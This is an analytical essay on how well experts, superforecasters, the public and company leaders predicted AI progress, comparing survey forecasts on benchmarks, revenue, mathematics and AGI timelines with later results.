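In the first five and a half years after the 2016 survey, AI seems to have progressed faster than the researchers expected in writing and programming, and more slowly in games and robotics. Later results mostly fit this pattern. The researchers misjudged which kinds of work would be hard for AI, rather than simply being too cautious about its progress.

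### The surprise in mathematics

Forecasters were little better at anticipating progress in mathematics as the first proof approached. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, 21 months before that proof, the median estimate for solving a problem of this kind was about 2054, according to Todd. That was four years later than the 2023 estimate, though a change in statistical method could explain a difference that small.

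The expert panel LEAP was more optimistic. Murphy and colleagues report that its median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Todd, who is also on the panel, gave a 7% chance of a solution by December 2027.

These forecasts allowed for an early success. If the chance is the same every year, a median of 27 years from October 2023 implies about a 7% chance of a solution by September 2026, and so does the panel's 60% chance by 2040. One early proof would therefore be weak evidence of bad forecasting. But hundreds of other open problems were solved at around the same time, which suggests that forecasters misjudged AI's mathematical ability in general.

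Todd gives two reasons for having been so far off. FrontierMath, whose problems have known answers, saturated much faster than Todd expected, and the gap between solving such problems and having new insights was smaller than expected. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to predict the progress in mathematics. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

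### A survey of forecasts for 2025

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast AI's progress by the end of that year. Epoch AI worked with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project to analyse the answers of the 421 participants. Most came through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. They were mostly junior, and half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, seventeen years before the median date in AI Impacts' 2023 survey.

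| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning problems (1 = human baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, real software issues | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, professional hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
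| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Epoch AI concludes that the participants were mostly right about benchmarks. That is fair for the group as a whole but a little generous, since they were very close on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% and the best SWE-bench score from 55% to 71.7%. About two-thirds of participants answered after that, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. This gave them an advantage, because a rise to 40% is much easier to foresee from 24% than from 2%.

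The participants expected only about half the revenue that the three companies reached. One cause was that the survey gave them an outdated starting figure, OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By the end of that year, the three companies' annualised revenue was about $6.4 billion. But revenue then grew almost fivefold, so even someone who knew the newer figure and expected it to triple would have forecast only $19 billion.

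The participants also underestimated one danger. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats from medium to high, and it did. Many had doubted that a model could meaningfully help a non-expert make such a weapon.

Participants who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later. They tended to forecast higher benchmark scores. Those who expected it later did slightly better overall, but the difference was not statistically significant. Some people with short timelines still forecast well. Daniel Kokotajlo came 41st of 413, and two of his colleagues at the AI Futures Project came 10th and 16th.

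AI Futures Project notes that, since the group was about right on benchmarks and had a median of 2030 for HLMI, the results would "naively" suggest that HLMI is on track for 2030. But people with later dates forecast the benchmarks equally well, so the same reasoning would put HLMI on track for their dates too. The two write-ups also describe the milestone differently. Epoch AI's definition covers every task, seemingly including robotics, while the AI Futures Project's covers only cognitive tasks.

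### The expert panel's near-term forecasts

LEAP's experts also underestimated AI scores on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on its hard problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed on 20 December. That was about five years earlier than the median expert expected.

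However, a reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2's score meant five correct answers. The four best earlier models had each solved one problem, for a total of three different problems. A model with a true success rate of 14% would get at least five out of 15 about 5% of the time, so luck on one attempt is an unlikely explanation, but the highest score among many models will always include some luck.

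Forecasts also varied widely around the median. A quarter of the superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% by 2030, so some members of the panel were not surprised.

The experts' forecast of METR's time horizon also looks too low. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert in the panel's spring 2026 survey expected the horizon at 80% success to grow from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which implies a doubling about every seven months. Superforecasters expected 3.5 hours and the public 3. With a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes, Mythos Preview achieved most of the expected increase in under three weeks. The forecast was still open then, but it will be right only if progress almost stops for the rest of the year.

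Forecasters had made similar errors before. In September 2025 the institute published a paper showing that both experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on three earlier benchmarks, MATH (mathematics), MMLU (general knowledge) and QuALITY (reading).

### Todd's comparison of forecasters

In October 2026 Todd, who writes about AI, compared forecasts by superforecasters, AI experts, the public and company leaders with about 18 months of progress. Todd also included his own predictions from a March 2025 article and from LEAP. For most questions, Todd compares a central forecast with the latest result and notes whether progress was faster or slower than forecast.

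| Measure | Forecast | Latest result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company | *AI 2027*: $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |

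Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and that experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. If they said something would happen in six months, a good guess was that it would take six to 18.

Three of Todd's formal forecasts were within the stated range, and two predicted much slower progress than occurred. Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high. Todd, like most forecasters, also correctly expected AI to have little effect on economic growth or employment by now.

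Todd attributes the slow forecasts partly to uncertainty in early 2025 about whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. Many of Todd's forecasts were halfway between the fast and slow trends, and the fast trend continued. This is a reasonable way to forecast, and it would have looked wise if progress had slowed.

The comparison is useful but can't establish which group forecasts best. Todd chose the questions and graded some of his own answers, and several questions run to the end of 2026. Comparing central forecasts also ignores how confident people were, which a proper scoring rule would take into account. Most of the questions depend on how fast AI improves in general, so one wrong belief about that pace can produce half a dozen misses. When progress is fast, whoever expected the fastest progress will score best, whether or not they had good reasons.

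Todd's verdict on company leaders is rather generous, because an event that takes 18 months instead of six has taken three times as long as promised. Todd also worked out the six-to-18-month rule after seeing the results, and it has not yet been tested on new predictions. If leaders' claims about AGI ran late by the same factor, AGI promised in two years could take up to six.

### Forecasts that came too early

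Some well-known predictions have failed because they expected too much. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five public predictions by August 2026 and counted four as missed:

- Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete
- Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025
- Elon Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025
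- Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

The one success was a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Five predictions are too few to support a success rate, and those in the ledger were deliberately chosen for their prominence. Some of the ledger's verdicts are also debatable, since companies did use AI agents in 2025 and "join the workforce" has no exact meaning. Amodei's prediction may still come true later than he forecast. By October 2026, AI was writing most of Google DeepMind's production code, although that is only one company and "most" may be well short of 90%.

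The predictions in the scenario *AI 2027*, many of them numerical, have been checked more carefully. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, found that progress on the numerical predictions had been about 65% as fast as predicted, though most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. With more data, they raised the estimate to about 75% in July 2026. At that speed, changes that the scenario expected to take a year would take 16 months.

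Todd counts *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts, and notes that it described the course of events its authors thought most likely, which was earlier than their median forecast. Missing by a third is better than missing by twenty years, but a scenario can be fairly accurate about 2025 and still be wrong about 2027, when AI research accelerates sharply in the scenario.

Metaculus forecasters have erred in both directions on AI questions that have resolved. In a tournament with prize money that Open Philanthropy studied, they underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in measures based on research papers, and to a lesser extent in economic measures. Earlier analyses found that Metaculus forecasts on AI were significantly better than chance but worse than the average for all questions on the site. Some past median dates for weakly general AI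 have also gone by without the question resolving.

The tournament's participants somewhat overestimated economic measures, but forecasters in 2025 greatly underestimated AI companies' revenue. Assuming that forecasters always underestimate progress would therefore have been wrong for the earlier economic forecasts, and it may be wrong again if AI companies' revenue growth slows.

### What the errors imply for AGI dates

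Surprisingly high benchmark scores do little to settle whether forecasters' AGI dates are too late. The forecasters may have underestimated AI progress in general, in which case their AGI dates are probably too late, or the benchmarks may have been easier than they looked. Either would produce surprisingly high scores, so evidence from outside the tests is more useful.

AI's solutions to open problems in mathematics are the best evidence against the sceptic, because nobody wrote those problems as a test for AI and no answers existed for a model to learn. Todd had expected high benchmark scores well before new discoveries, but the two came at almost the same time. At least in mathematics, the benchmarks were a good guide to real ability.

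Revenue and use at work also grew faster than forecast. This suggests that AI was becoming more useful as well as better at tests, because customers don't pay for benchmark scores. Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's view that models are becoming more impressive at the rate people with short timelines predict, but more useful at the slower rate people with long timelines predict. Epoch AI thinks the 2025 survey largely supports Patel, with revenue as a possible exception. But revenue was the survey's only direct measure of usefulness, and it was nearly double the forecast, so it seems to matter more than the results that support him.

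Sceptics still have good evidence from other kinds of work. AI agents failed at open-ended research in 2026, and AI has not yet been shown to do the physical tasks in the 2023 survey. Epoch AI also warns that RE-Bench problems are unusually tidy, with quick feedback and little code, so beating the human baseline on them doesn't show that AI can take over AI research. The lack of any large effect on employment supports neither side, because people with short timelines mostly predicted it too.

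Correcting AGI dates by the size of the errors in mathematics would be a mistake. In 2023, researchers expected AI to take 27 years to solve a Millennium Prize problem, and it took about a ninth of that. Their forecast for HLMI was 24 years. Dividing that by nine would have put HLMI in mid-2026, when machines still could not do every task better and more cheaply than people.

The correction should depend on the kind of work a milestone covers. Forecasts for intellectual work with easily checked results were much too late, and dates for similar work that AI has yet to master are probably too late as well. LEAP's median of 2050 for AGI is suspect because it covers only non-physical work and the same panel's programming forecast for 2030 came true within weeks. That median might not be too late, though, because the panel's definition also includes jobs such as psychotherapy, where good results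 are hard to measure.

Researchers could be off by 24 years in their forecast for mathematics and still be right about when HLMI will arrive, if physical tasks such as wiring a house take as long to automate as they expected.
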